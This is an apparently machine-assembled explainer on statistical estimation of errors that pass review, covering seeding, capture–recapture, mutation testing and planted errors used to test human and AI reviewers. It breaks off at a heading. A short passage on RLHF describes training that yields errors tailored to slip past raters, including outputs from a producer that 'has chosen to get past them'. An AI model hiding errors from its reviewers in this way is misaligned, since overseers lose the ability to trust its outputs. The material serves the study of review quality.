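# Estimating the rate of undetected errors in outputs that passed human review

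## What an escaped error is and why review results do not reveal how many there are

Organisations check most consequential work before they use it. Journals send manuscripts to referees, programmers read each other's code, a second radiologist looks at a scan, and companies that train language models pay people to read the models' answers and mark the bad ones. Some errors get past these reviewers. Researchers in quality control, medicine, software engineering and, more recently, AI evaluation have worked on the statistical problem of estimating how many. The problem is difficult in every field because a review leaves a record of only the errors that the reviewers found.

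### Terms

An *output* is the unit under review, such as a document, a program or a chatbot's answer. An *error* is anything in the output that makes it wrong by the applicable standard. In *review*, a person examines the output and passes it, rejects it, or passes it after someone has fixed what the reviewer found. An *escaped error* is an error in an output that has passed review, and the *residual error rate* is the share of passed outputs that contain at least one escaped error.

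*Detection probability* is the chance that a given reviewer finds a given error. It varies between reviewers and between errors. Almost anyone will notice a missing page, but very few people will notice a wrong constant in a formula. The variation between errors is called *heterogeneity*, and it complicates nearly every estimate of how many errors remain.

Somebody has to decide what counts as an error. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, defines a *reference standard* as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. It keeps the term "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. Most reviewed work has no gold standard, so the reference standard is a more careful judge than the reviewer who passed the work.

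Work on AI evaluation often assumes that human judgements are correct. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study language models that grade other models' answers, and they define an answer's true label as the one humans give it. This definition is sensible for measuring an automated grader, but it means that a human reviewer can never pass an error. To apply the same mathematics to human review, one has to treat the human as the grader and find some better judgement to serve as the truth.

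### Counting errors and counting wrong outputs

One might want to estimate either the number of errors left in a body of work or the share of passed outputs that are wrong. A software team usually cares about the number, since each fault needs its own repair, while someone about to rely on a single answer cares about the share.

Converting one into the other takes an assumption about how the errors are spread. The usual one, which Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, also adopt, is that the number of errors per output follows a Poisson distribution, the distribution that results when errors fall independently and no output attracts more of them than another. Write λ for the mean number of errors per output and *p* for the detection probability. Review then misses λ(1 − *p*) errors per output on average, and the share of outputs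 with at least one missed error is

$$r = 1 - e^{-\lambda(1-p)}.$$

Suppose 1,000 documents contain 500 errors, a reviewer finds 60% of them, and the writers fix those. That leaves 200 errors, or 0.2 per document, and the Poisson formula gives a residual error rate of 18%. The rate is a little under 20% because some documents contain two or more errors. The formula assumes that errors fall randomly across documents. If the 200 errors were instead in ten documents with twenty each, the residual error rate would be 1%. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when an author is tired or misunderstands a requirement, so the formula will often overestimate the share of wrong outputs for a given number of errors.

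The detection rate also differs between individual errors and whole outputs. A reviewer who finds each error with probability 0.6, independently, will reject an output with one error 60% of the time and an output with three errors about 94% of the time. Most of the wrong outputs that pass therefore contain few errors.

### The residual error rate from three numbers

At the level of whole outputs, three numbers fix the residual error rate. Let π be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The wrong outputs that pass make up π(1 − *d*) of the total and the right ones that pass make up (1 − π)(1 − *f*), so

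$$r = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The reviewer rejects 120 wrong outputs and passes 80. Of the 800 right outputs, the reviewer rejects 40 and passes 760. So 840 outputs pass, 80 of them wrong, and the residual error rate is 9.5%.

Review has roughly halved the error rate here, from 20% to 9.5%, even though the reviewer caught well over half of the wrong outputs. The residual error rate depends not only on the reviewer but also, heavily, on how many outputs were wrong before review. If the same reviewer checked a batch with only 20 wrong outputs in 1,000, the residual error rate would be under 1%. With 500 wrong outputs, it would be about 30%.

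### Why the pass rate does not settle it

An organisation that runs a review normally knows one number from the example, the 840 that passed. Quite different situations produce that number:

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Outputs passed | Wrong among the passed | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 100% | 0% | 840 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 70% | 10% | 840 | 30 | 3.6% |
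| 200 | 60% | 5% | 840 | 80 | 9.5% |
| 400 | 32.5% | 5% | 840 | 270 | 32.1% |
| 600 | 16% | 16% | 840 | 504 | 60.0% |

The reviewer in the last row rejects outputs at random, but the pass rate does not distinguish this reviewer from the perfect one in the first row. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case of a judge who accepts every output and so reports that 100% are correct, regardless of how many actually are.

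In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an automated quality gate on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate fired only when the system crashed or failed a hard-coded check, and nobody had connected it to the language model that scored quality, so its perfect pass rate carried no information about quality.

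Counting individual errors instead of flawed outputs does not reveal how many escaped either. Gadrich and Katriel show that with one inspector, the distribution of defects found per item depends only on λ*p*, the average number of defects per item (λ) times the unknown probability of detecting each one (*p*). An average of ten defects per item with a 40% chance of finding each and an average of five with an 80% chance both yield four finds per item on average, with the same distribution. Inspecting more items makes the estimate of λ*p* more precise but does not separate λ from *p*.

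If somebody has measured *d* and *f*, the problem becomes solvable. Writing *R* for the share of outputs that the reviewer rejects, one can work back to the share that were wrong:

$$\pi = \frac{R - f}{d - f}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the example, the estimator gives (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20, which is correct. However, the result is sensitive to errors in the measured detection rate. If the true detection rate for wrong outputs is 60%, measuring it as 70% gives an estimated residual error rate of 6.0%, while measuring it as 50% gives 14.6%. For the ordering chatbot's gate, where *d* and *f* are both zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

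The problem gets worse as *d* − *f* shrinks, that is, as the reviewer gets closer to guessing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this for language-model judges and also found that accuracy measured on one source of outputs may not hold for another, which seems to be the more serious problem in practice.

When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, its *d* − *f* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, not clearly different from guessing, for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Bossuyt and colleagues treat it as settled that the error rates of medical tests also vary with the patients and with the tests those patients have already had. Correcting an estimate with a detection rate measured on last year's outputs, or on easier ones, can make it less accurate than the raw estimate.

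### Agreement is not accuracy

A high rate of agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence that their verdicts are right, though organisations that cannot measure accuracy often report it instead. In the running example, suppose two reviewers each reject 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If they reject the same outputs, they agree on all 1,000, and 80 of the 840 that pass are wrong. If they err independently, they agree on only about 828, but fewer errors escape when the organisation passes only what both accept. Of the 754 outputs that then pass, 32 are wrong, a residual error rate of 4.2%. *Reviewer dependence*, the tendency of reviewers to find or miss the same errors more often than chance would produce, raises agreement and removes most of the benefit of a second reviewer.

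High agreement is also easy to reach when errors are rare, because two inattentive reviewers will both say "no error" nearly every time. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement statistics for language data, recommends measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. These measures help with inattention but not with shared blind spots, since the two identical reviewers above would still get a perfect score.

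In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked chatbot answers to medical questions, section by section. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time, but nearly all of that was agreement that a section had no error. When at least one annotator in a pair marked an error, both did only 13% of the time. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections. In 70% of the comparisons between an annotator and an expert, the expert saw an error and the annotator did not, while the reverse happened in under 3%.

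The 834 sections were mostly ones where annotators had disagreed or GPT-5 had flagged a possible error, so errors were bound to be common among them, and the 70% is not an error rate for the chatbots or a general miss rate for the annotators. When two experts judged the same section, they disagreed about a fifth of the time, so their judgments are not a gold standard. Still, 389 of the sections reached the experts only because GPT-5 had flagged something that no annotator had, and looking for disagreement among the annotators would not have found them.

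Zhang and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. Two annotators independently labelled 80 of the chatbot's conversations and agreed on 72. Of the eight disagreements, seven were real defects that one of them had missed. The disagreements showed that each annotator was missing defects, but a defect that both missed would have counted as agreement.

### When the ratings are also the target

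So far the outputs have had no connection to the reviewers' habits, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, creates one. People compare or score a model's outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. Human judgement is therefore both the check on quality and the target of training. Training discourages errors that raters notice but not errors they miss, and a missed error that makes an answer more persuasive may even raise its rating.

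*Adaptively hidden errors* are errors that survive because selection has favoured outputs that get past the reviewers, or because whatever produces the outputs has chosen to get past them. They need not involve intent. To continue the example with made-up numbers, suppose training leaves 200 of 1,000 outputs wrong, but the reviewer now rejects only 20% of the wrong ones and 2.5% of the right ones. The pass rate rises from 84% to 94%, which looks like progress, but the residual error rate also rises, from 9.5% to 17%.

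Training on agreement can go wrong in a related way. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) redrew the same chart in several styles, asked vision-language models the same question about each version, and trained them on the most common answer. Accuracy fell in all five runs. The study used no human raters, so it is an analogy to RLHF and not a test of it, but it shows that a signal can track correctness before training and still be a poor training target.

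### What else one has to know

Every method for estimating escaped errors uses information that a list of passes and rejections lacks. Seeding plants known errors among the *natural errors*, those made in producing the work, and uses the share of planted errors that reviewers find to estimate their detection probability. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between the errors found in independent searches of the same work. Extrapolation from a discovery curve uses the order in which errors were found and the effort spent finding them, assuming that a slowing rate of finds means fewer errors are left. In re-grading, experts judge a sample of passed outputs again with more care, which provides a better reference standard. Critique models, language models that read an output and write down the problems they find, add another search, and the errors they tend to miss may differ from those missed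 by the people who passed the work.

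## Seeding programs with known faults

In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg proposed planting errors in programs and seeing how many of them the programmers found. He borrowed the idea from SAGE, the American air-defence system, whose operators watched radar screens for aircraft that rarely came. SAGE displayed artificial aircraft to keep the operators alert and, because it recorded each one, could also measure how many each operator noticed. Weinberg mainly wanted to train programmers and cure their overconfidence, but he saw that the rate at which someone found planted errors would also indicate how fast that person was finding unknown ones. He admitted that nobody could imitate program errors as well as SAGE could imitate aircraft, a limitation that caused most of the later trouble with the method.

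In a 1972 technical report, *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*, Harlan Mills of IBM worked out how to use planted errors to estimate the number of undetected ones. As Pfleeger (1998) describes the procedure in *Software Quality*, one member of the test team puts a known number of faults (errors in code) into the program. The other members then look for as many faults as they can, without knowing which ones their colleague planted. Researchers have since planted errors in scientific manuscripts to test referees, and AI developers insert bugs into code to train critique models.

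### The estimate

Suppose the team plants *S* seeded faults, or seeds, and the testers find *s* of them along with *n* natural faults. The share of seeds found, *s*/*S*, is an estimate of the testers' detection probability. If the testers are equally good at finding natural faults, *n* is about the same share of the unknown total *N*, so

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n}{s/S} = \frac{nS}{s}.$$

*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) gives an example with 100 seeded faults. The testers find 73 of them and 219 natural faults. Dividing 219 by 0.73 gives an estimated 300 natural faults in all, so an estimated 81 remain.

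*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, gets the same answer with a method biologists use to count fish. A biologist tags some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a new catch is tagged. In software, the seeds correspond to the tagged fish. The testers found 292 faults, a quarter of them seeds, so the 100 seeds should be about a quarter of all the faults in the program. That makes 400 faults, or 300 without the seeds.

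### How many seeds it takes

The estimate of 81 remaining faults is imprecise. Finding 73 of 100 seeds is consistent with a detection probability of about 63% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval), so between about 50 and 130 faults could remain. If the testers found seven of only ten seeds, the interval would be 35% to 93%. With the same 219 natural faults found, between 16 and 410 could remain, a range too wide to help much in deciding whether to release the program.

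An example in the Air Force report shows how much a single seed can change the estimate. A program contains 80 natural faults and 20 seeds, and a tester finds 25 faults. If five of the 25 are seeds, the estimate of natural faults is 80, which is correct. If six are seeds, the estimate drops to 63, and if four are, it rises to 105.

In that example, finding one seed too few adds 25 to the estimate, while finding one too many takes off only 17. This lopsidedness makes the estimate too high on average, and if the tester finds no seeds at all it is undefined. A correction based on work by the statistician Douglas Chapman fixes both problems. In the notation above it is

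$$\hat{N} = \frac{n(S+1)}{s+1},$$

which gives 299 instead of 300 in Cameron's example. The correction matters more when the tester finds few seeds, but it does little about the noise. In another of the Air Force report's examples, a program has 270 faults including 60 seeds, and the tester finds 60 faults. The uncorrected estimate of the total averages 284 and the corrected one 270, but the typical error (the root-mean-square error) only falls from about 68 to 60.

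A team may therefore need to plant many faults to get a usefully precise estimate. Suppose a program has about 150 faults, including 45 that the team planted as seeds. If the tester finds 45 faults, about 13 of them seeds, the report's method estimates the total with a typical error of 30. Subtracting the seeds leaves an estimate of about 105 natural faults, with the same typical error.

Seeds also take up testers' time. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compared seeding with estimates that use only the record of ordinary testing, allowing the same number of detections for each. A few seeds greatly improved precision when testing had been light. Once testers had found about two thirds of the faults, though, seeding gained nothing if they removed each fault as they found it, because the extra information only just made up for the extra detections. By this comparison,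 the team in Cameron's example may have tested too thoroughly to benefit from its seeds. The comparison assumes that every detection takes the same effort and that every fault is equally likely to be found, which favours the method without seeds, since there is no other information about detection probability when seeds aren't used.

Seeding can also support a claim that a program has no natural faults left. If testers find all *S* seeds and no natural faults, Pfleeger gives the confidence in this claim as *S*/(*S* + 1), which is 91% for 10 seeds and 98% for 49. One way to get the 91% is to assume that the program contains one natural fault, exactly as hard to find as each of the 10 seeds. Testers would then find all the seeds before the natural fault with probability 1/11, or 9%, and the confidence is the remaining 91%.

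Pfleeger interprets the 91% as the probability that the program is free of faults. This can't be right in general, because the formula ignores how likely the program was to have faults before testing. If testers found ten seeded faults and no others in a large new program, the most likely explanation would be that the seeds were too easy to find.

### When the seeds are too easy or too hard

The whole method assumes that testers are as likely to find a natural fault as a seeded one. Write *p*ₙ for the average detection probability of natural faults and *p*ₛ for that of seeds. The testers find about *Np*ₙ natural faults and *Sp*ₛ seeds, so the estimate comes out at roughly

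$$\hat{N} \approx N \cdot \frac{p_n}{p_s}.$$

If the seeds are easier than the natural faults, the estimate is too low, and if they are harder, it is too high. In Cameron's example the testers found 73% of the seeds, so the estimate is 81 remaining faults whatever share of the natural faults they found:

| Share of natural faults found | True total | Truly remaining | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
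| 50% | 438 | 219 | 81 |
| 60% | 365 | 146 | 81 |
| 73% | 300 | 81 | 81 |
| 90% | 243 | 24 | 81 |

The relative error is larger for the number of faults remaining than for the total. In the first row, the estimated total is 68% of the true total, but the estimated remainder is only 37% of the true remainder.

Knight and Ammann (1985) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. They took 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job and made 408 versions of them, each with one seeded fault. They measured a fault's difficulty by the mean time to failure, which is how long the program runs on average before it produces a wrong result.

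A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, lists three assumptions. The experiment supported the assumption that seeded and natural faults are about equally hard to find, and both kinds could be arbitrarily difficult. The summary rejects the assumption that all faults of the same type are equally hard to find. It also rejects the assumption that faults do not interfere with one another, because a seed occasionally corrected a natural fault.

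The evidence that the two sets of faults are equally hard to find seems fairly weak. Both sets can range from trivial to nearly undetectable even if one has far more trivial faults, and the estimate depends on the averages. Also, mean time to failure measures how quickly running the program exposes a fault, which could be quite different from how easily a reader would notice it in the code. For example, a wrong constant that few readers notice may spoil every result and cause a failure at once.

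Seeding can work even when difficulty varies within a type of fault, as long as the seeds have the same mix of easy and hard faults as the program. The Air Force report shows this with a program of 2,000 faults, 100 of them seeds. Of both the seeds and the natural faults, 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. The tester finds 40% of the easy faults, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which comes to 580 faults, including 29 seeds. The estimate is 580 × 100/29 = 2,000 faults, or 1,900 natural ones, which is correct even though the tester finds no hard faults. If all 100 seeds had been easy, the tester would have found about 40 of them and 551 natural faults, and the estimate would have been 1,378 natural faults instead of 1,900.

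It is hard to know what mix of faults to plant. Pfleeger notes that nobody knows a program's typical faults before finding them, and suggests copying seeds from the records of similar past projects. This only helps an organisation that has such projects, and projects that look similar may have quite different faults. Even good records contain only the faults that somebody found, so seeds copied from them will tend to leave out the kind that escapes detection. Faults of the same type also vary in how hard they are to find, so planting each type in the right proportion does not guarantee the right mix of difficulty.

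### Leftover seeds and familiar ones

In Cameron's example, 27 seeds and 81 natural faults are still in the program when testing stops, so the team itself added a quarter of the remaining faults. Cameron repeats a warning about this from SWEBOK, a guide to accepted practice in software engineering. The team can use its list to remove the seeds, but each removal changes a program that people have just finished testing. If a seed was cancelling out a natural fault, as sometimes happened in Knight and Ammann's programs, removing the seed brings the fault back.

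Testers may also get used to the seeds. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) studied developers whose tools regularly showed them artificial faults that their tests had missed. Over time, the developers wrote stronger tests, sometimes anticipating the artificial faults. Stronger tests improve the software if they also catch real faults, but if testers improve mainly at finding seeds, the estimate of remaining faults will be too low. Suppose the testers in Cameron's example learn their colleague's habits and now find 90 of the 100 seeds, but still only 219 natural faults. The estimated remainder falls from 81 to 24, even though the program still has as many undetected faults as before.

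Seeds can be too easy for automated tools as well. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, and researchers often compare fuzzers by how many planted bugs they find. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that fuzzers discovered planted bugs significantly faster than natural ones, by median discovery time. One reason is that the planting tools run the program first and then put bugs along paths already reached. Putting bugs in arbitrary places does not solve this, because there may be no input that triggers them. Seeds that are easier to find than natural bugs would make the estimate of natural bugs too low.

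### What mutation testing says about artificial faults

Much of the recent evidence on artificial faults comes from mutation testing, which measures how good a set of automated tests is. A tool makes many copies of a program and changes one small thing in each. Cameron's example is a program that divides whole numbers by repeated subtraction. One altered copy, or mutant, starts the quotient at 1 instead of 0, and another subtracts 1 from it at each step instead of adding 1. If any test fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" it, and the score is the share of mutants killed. Each seed is in its own copy, so it cannot be left in the finished program or interfere with other seeds. Mutation testing evaluates automated tests rather than human reviewers, so what follows applies to human review only by analogy.

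Two hypotheses justify such simple changes. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes are often small. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests good enough to catch simple faults will probably catch complicated ones too.

Researchers check the second hypothesis using real faults whose failing tests are known. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016) treats a mutant as coupled to a real fault if a test that exposes the fault also kills the mutant, and the tests that miss the fault do not kill it. The best-known result concerns 357 real faults from five Java programs. According to the summary in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants of the common kinds, and 17% were not coupled to any mutant.

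That is better than Weinberg might have expected, but the 17% could greatly change an estimate of the remaining faults. In an extreme case, testers would find 73% of the faults that resemble seeds and none of the 17% that do not. Their overall detection probability would then be about 61%, and the 219 faults they found would imply a total of 361, with 142 remaining instead of 81. Real testers would presumably find some of the unusual faults. However, the 357 faults had all been found and fixed, and the share without a matching mutant may well be higher among undetected faults.

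Coupling is also a weaker property than equal difficulty. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses a closer measure, the Ochiai coefficient, alongside it. Let *F*ₘ be the set of tests that fail on the mutant and *F*ᵦ the set that fail on the real bug. The coefficient is

$$O = \frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m|\,|F_b|}},$$

which is 1 if exactly the same tests fail on both and 0 if no test does. If two tests expose a real bug and the same two plus six others kill the mutant, the coefficient is 2/√16 = 0.5. Either of the tests for the bug would also catch the mutant, but four times as many tests catch the mutant as catch the bug. As a seed, it would be too easy.

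Many mutants are near-duplicates, so a large number of them is weaker evidence than it appears. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) generated 393,496 mutants from the program versions containing the same 357 faults, and tests detected 245,767 of them. Only 21,738 were "subsuming" mutants, meaning roughly that tests that kill these will kill the rest. The confidence intervals for seeding assume that each seed is separate evidence, so they would be far too narrow with this many near-duplicates. According to the same paper, mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults are. It also cites a study by Patterson and colleagues on choosing the order in which to run tests, which concluded that mutants may not be a good substitute for real faults.

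How well mutants substitute for real faults probably depends on the kind of program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutations may produce too many simple arithmetic or logic errors and too few of the algorithmic and data-structure faults common in numerical code. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found no earlier systematic work on whether deep-learning mutants resemble real faults, although they were already commonly used as substitutes.

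Language models can now write subtler faults than a fixed list of changes produces. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), models that were given a program's existing tests wrote faults designed to get past them. A more extensive set of tests missed 65 of these mutants. Nine behaved exactly like the original program and so were not faults, but 49 were serious bugs in unusual cases. One task, for example, was to count how often one string occurs in another, and no test used an empty string. Such faults are useful for finding gaps in a set of tests, but they would make poor seeds for an estimate unless the programmers' own faults were equally subtle. Otherwise, testers would miss a larger share of the seeds than of the natural faults, and the estimate would be too high.

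## Planting errors in scientific papers to test reviewers

Researchers have also planted errors in scientific manuscripts, usually to compare ways of reviewing rather than to estimate how many natural errors get through. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers from a medical journal's database, to test whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports improves reviews. The planted errors need not resemble natural ones as closely for this kind of comparison as for an estimate of escaped errors, because every group of reviewers gets the same ones.

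### What medical reviewers found

The most detailed results come from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised them, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. A third attended a one-day workshop after reviewing the first paper, a third received a self-teaching package, and the rest got no training.

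Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a detection probability of about 30%. The true probability may be lower, because the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it (2.11) than those who stayed (2.67).

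Reviewers also differed a lot in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later discussion of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If all reviewers were equally good and found each error independently, the standard deviation could not be much above 1.4. Some of the excess may come from reviewers who stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper, a possibility that Schroter and colleagues raise.

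Training helped a little. On the second paper, reviewers in the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and those in the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 in the untrained group. By the third paper the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. In the *BMJ* trial, even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors.

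The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the way patients were assigned to treatments could have favoured one of them. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Most reviewers recommended rejecting the papers, despite finding so few errors. In the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper after finding under a quarter of its major errors. That paper had nine major errors, so a reviewer with an independent 24% chance of finding each one would still find at least one about 91% of the time. The *BMJ* doesn't usually send its reviewers papers this bad, so the rejection rate is a poor guide to how many papers with one serious error pass review.

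### What AI reviewers found

Language models now review papers too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as typos and contradictions. Each type came in three levels of severity. For example, a subtle citation error slightly changed a number taken from the cited paper, while a blatant one reversed that paper's conclusion. Each preprint had three altered copies with four errors each, plus a clean copy for counting false alarms.

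The twelve systems they tested had very different detection rates. Six of them are shown here:

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, citations | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 46.7% | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 18.2% | 81.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 22.2% | 63.9% | 28.9% |
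| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 9.3% | 43.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 0% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |

Skepthical, which the same researchers built, combines models from three companies and must download the cited papers and check claims against them. This helped a lot with citations in astrophysics but not in machine learning, perhaps because the other models had already been trained on that literature. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning papers, did badly even in that field.

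Instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Claude Code, a coding agent, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and 61% when given long instructions, with the same model and tools both times. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers, while with the short request it only read the paper and replied.

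Nearly every system found more blatant errors than subtle ones. Skepthical and the better-instructed versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. The weakest systems missed nearly all the errors, including the blatant ones.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors planted in the 24 papers used for the main comparison. It caught 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis, 83% of the false claims and 70% of the faulty reasoning, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas and numbers. GPT-5.5 had found at least three quarters of the mathematical and numerical errors in the other benchmark when given long instructions. Detection rates can evidently be quite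 different between two benchmarks even when the planted errors sound like the same type.

Some of the planted errors that the system missed may not have been real errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, five ambiguous and two not errors. If the same proportions held for all the planted errors, and the system missed every one that was ambiguous or not an error, its detection rate for real errors would be about 87%.

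*Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (Alharbi, 2026) found much lower detection rates. It tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors planted in 55 machine-learning papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Pixtral-Large found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, but neither model found any of the reversed trends. Supplying the figures along with the text made detection worse.

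All three studies used language models to decide whether a review had found a planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues took a majority vote of three models from different companies. The models were unanimous 93.5% of the time, but a human checked the results for only one paper. Nguyen and colleagues required the review to quote the altered passage, at least roughly, and then had a model rate whether the explanation identified the same error. Alharbi rechecked 63 of the model's decisions and agreed with 92% of them. If a model counts errors as found when the review missed them, the detection rate will be too high and any estimate of the remaining errors too low.

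### Where human and AI reviewers comment

The detection rate of AI reviewers probably cannot be used to estimate that of human reviewers, because the two groups seem to look for different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared the official human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers with the combined comments of three AI systems. On average, about seven paragraphs per paper received comments from both humans and AI, nine from humans only, and nearly 15 from AI only. The average Jaccard similarity (the number of paragraphs both commented on divided by the number that either did) was 0.23.

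Humans wrote 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty or overall design, but only 39% of all comments. The AI systems wrote more than their share of the comments on experiments and mathematics. These were ordinary papers with no planted errors, and nobody established which comments were right, so the low overlap doesn't measure how many real errors the humans or the AI systems missed. Two reviewers can also comment on the same paragraph for different reasons. But the difference in topics suggests that planting only the technical errors AI reviewers tend to look for would make AI reviewers appear better substitutes for human reviewers than they are.

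### Experts checking an AI grader

Researchers can also plant errors in AI output that people are supposed to check. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts with teaching experience scored twelve teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI grader's scores and explanations and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. A check against the videos confirmed that 26 of the changed scores were wrong.

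If a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 for agreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for planted scores that were off by two points to 41% for those off by three and 55% for those off by four. The experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

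These rates depend on a debatable reference standard. One researcher set the correct scores after seeing the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and the experts' blind ratings agreed only moderately with one another. Some of the 10% may therefore be reasonable disagreement rather than false alarms.

### From a detection rate to a residual error rate

The 44% is the experts' detection rate, or *sensitivity*, for planted errors of these kinds and sizes. Estimating the residual error rate also requires knowing how many of the AI's scores were wrong before the experts reviewed them.

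Dong and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of the residual error rate, the share of accepted scores that are wrong. Of the 86 scores they left unaltered, six (about 7%) were more than one point from the reference. If the experts caught 44% of these natural errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores, about 4.5% of the scores they accepted would be wrong, and they would raise roughly three false alarms for every natural error they caught. Natural errors may well be smaller than planted ones, though. At the 29% detection rate for two-point errors, the residual error rate would be 5.6%.

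Usually nobody has a reference for the natural errors, so one has to estimate their rate from how often reviewers object. In this example, reviewers would object to about 12.4% of scores, most of them correct. The correction from the opening section then recovers the 7%, but only if the false-alarm rate is exactly right. Measuring that rate as 12% instead of 10% would lower the estimated share of wrong scores to about 1%.

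The seeding formula needs a count of the natural errors found. The clean copies in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark could provide one, since they contain no planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and the judges rejected about three as clearly false. If the other 103 were all real, separate errors, dividing 103 by Skepthical's detection rate of 70.6% gives a total of 146. Skepthical would then have missed 43 errors, or about three per paper.

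This is only an illustration, because the 103 include objections that the judges found ambiguous. It also assumes that the natural errors are split evenly among the four types, as the planted ones were. Skepthical would have missed only 22 if the natural errors were all general issues, where its detection rate was 82.2%, and 118 if they were all citation errors, where its rate was 46.7%.

A published trial report with 39 known natural discrepancies, such as percentages that no whole number of patients could produce, gives some idea of how badly the formula can fail when planted and natural errors differ. According to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers missed 95% of the discrepancies, so the average reader found about two. Someone who knew only that, and borrowed the 30% detection rate from the *BMJ* trial,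 would estimate that the report contained about seven. This isn't a fair test of the *BMJ* figure, because the two studies had different readers and different kinds of error, but an editor without better data would be tempted to borrow a detection rate in this way.

### What severity grading fixes

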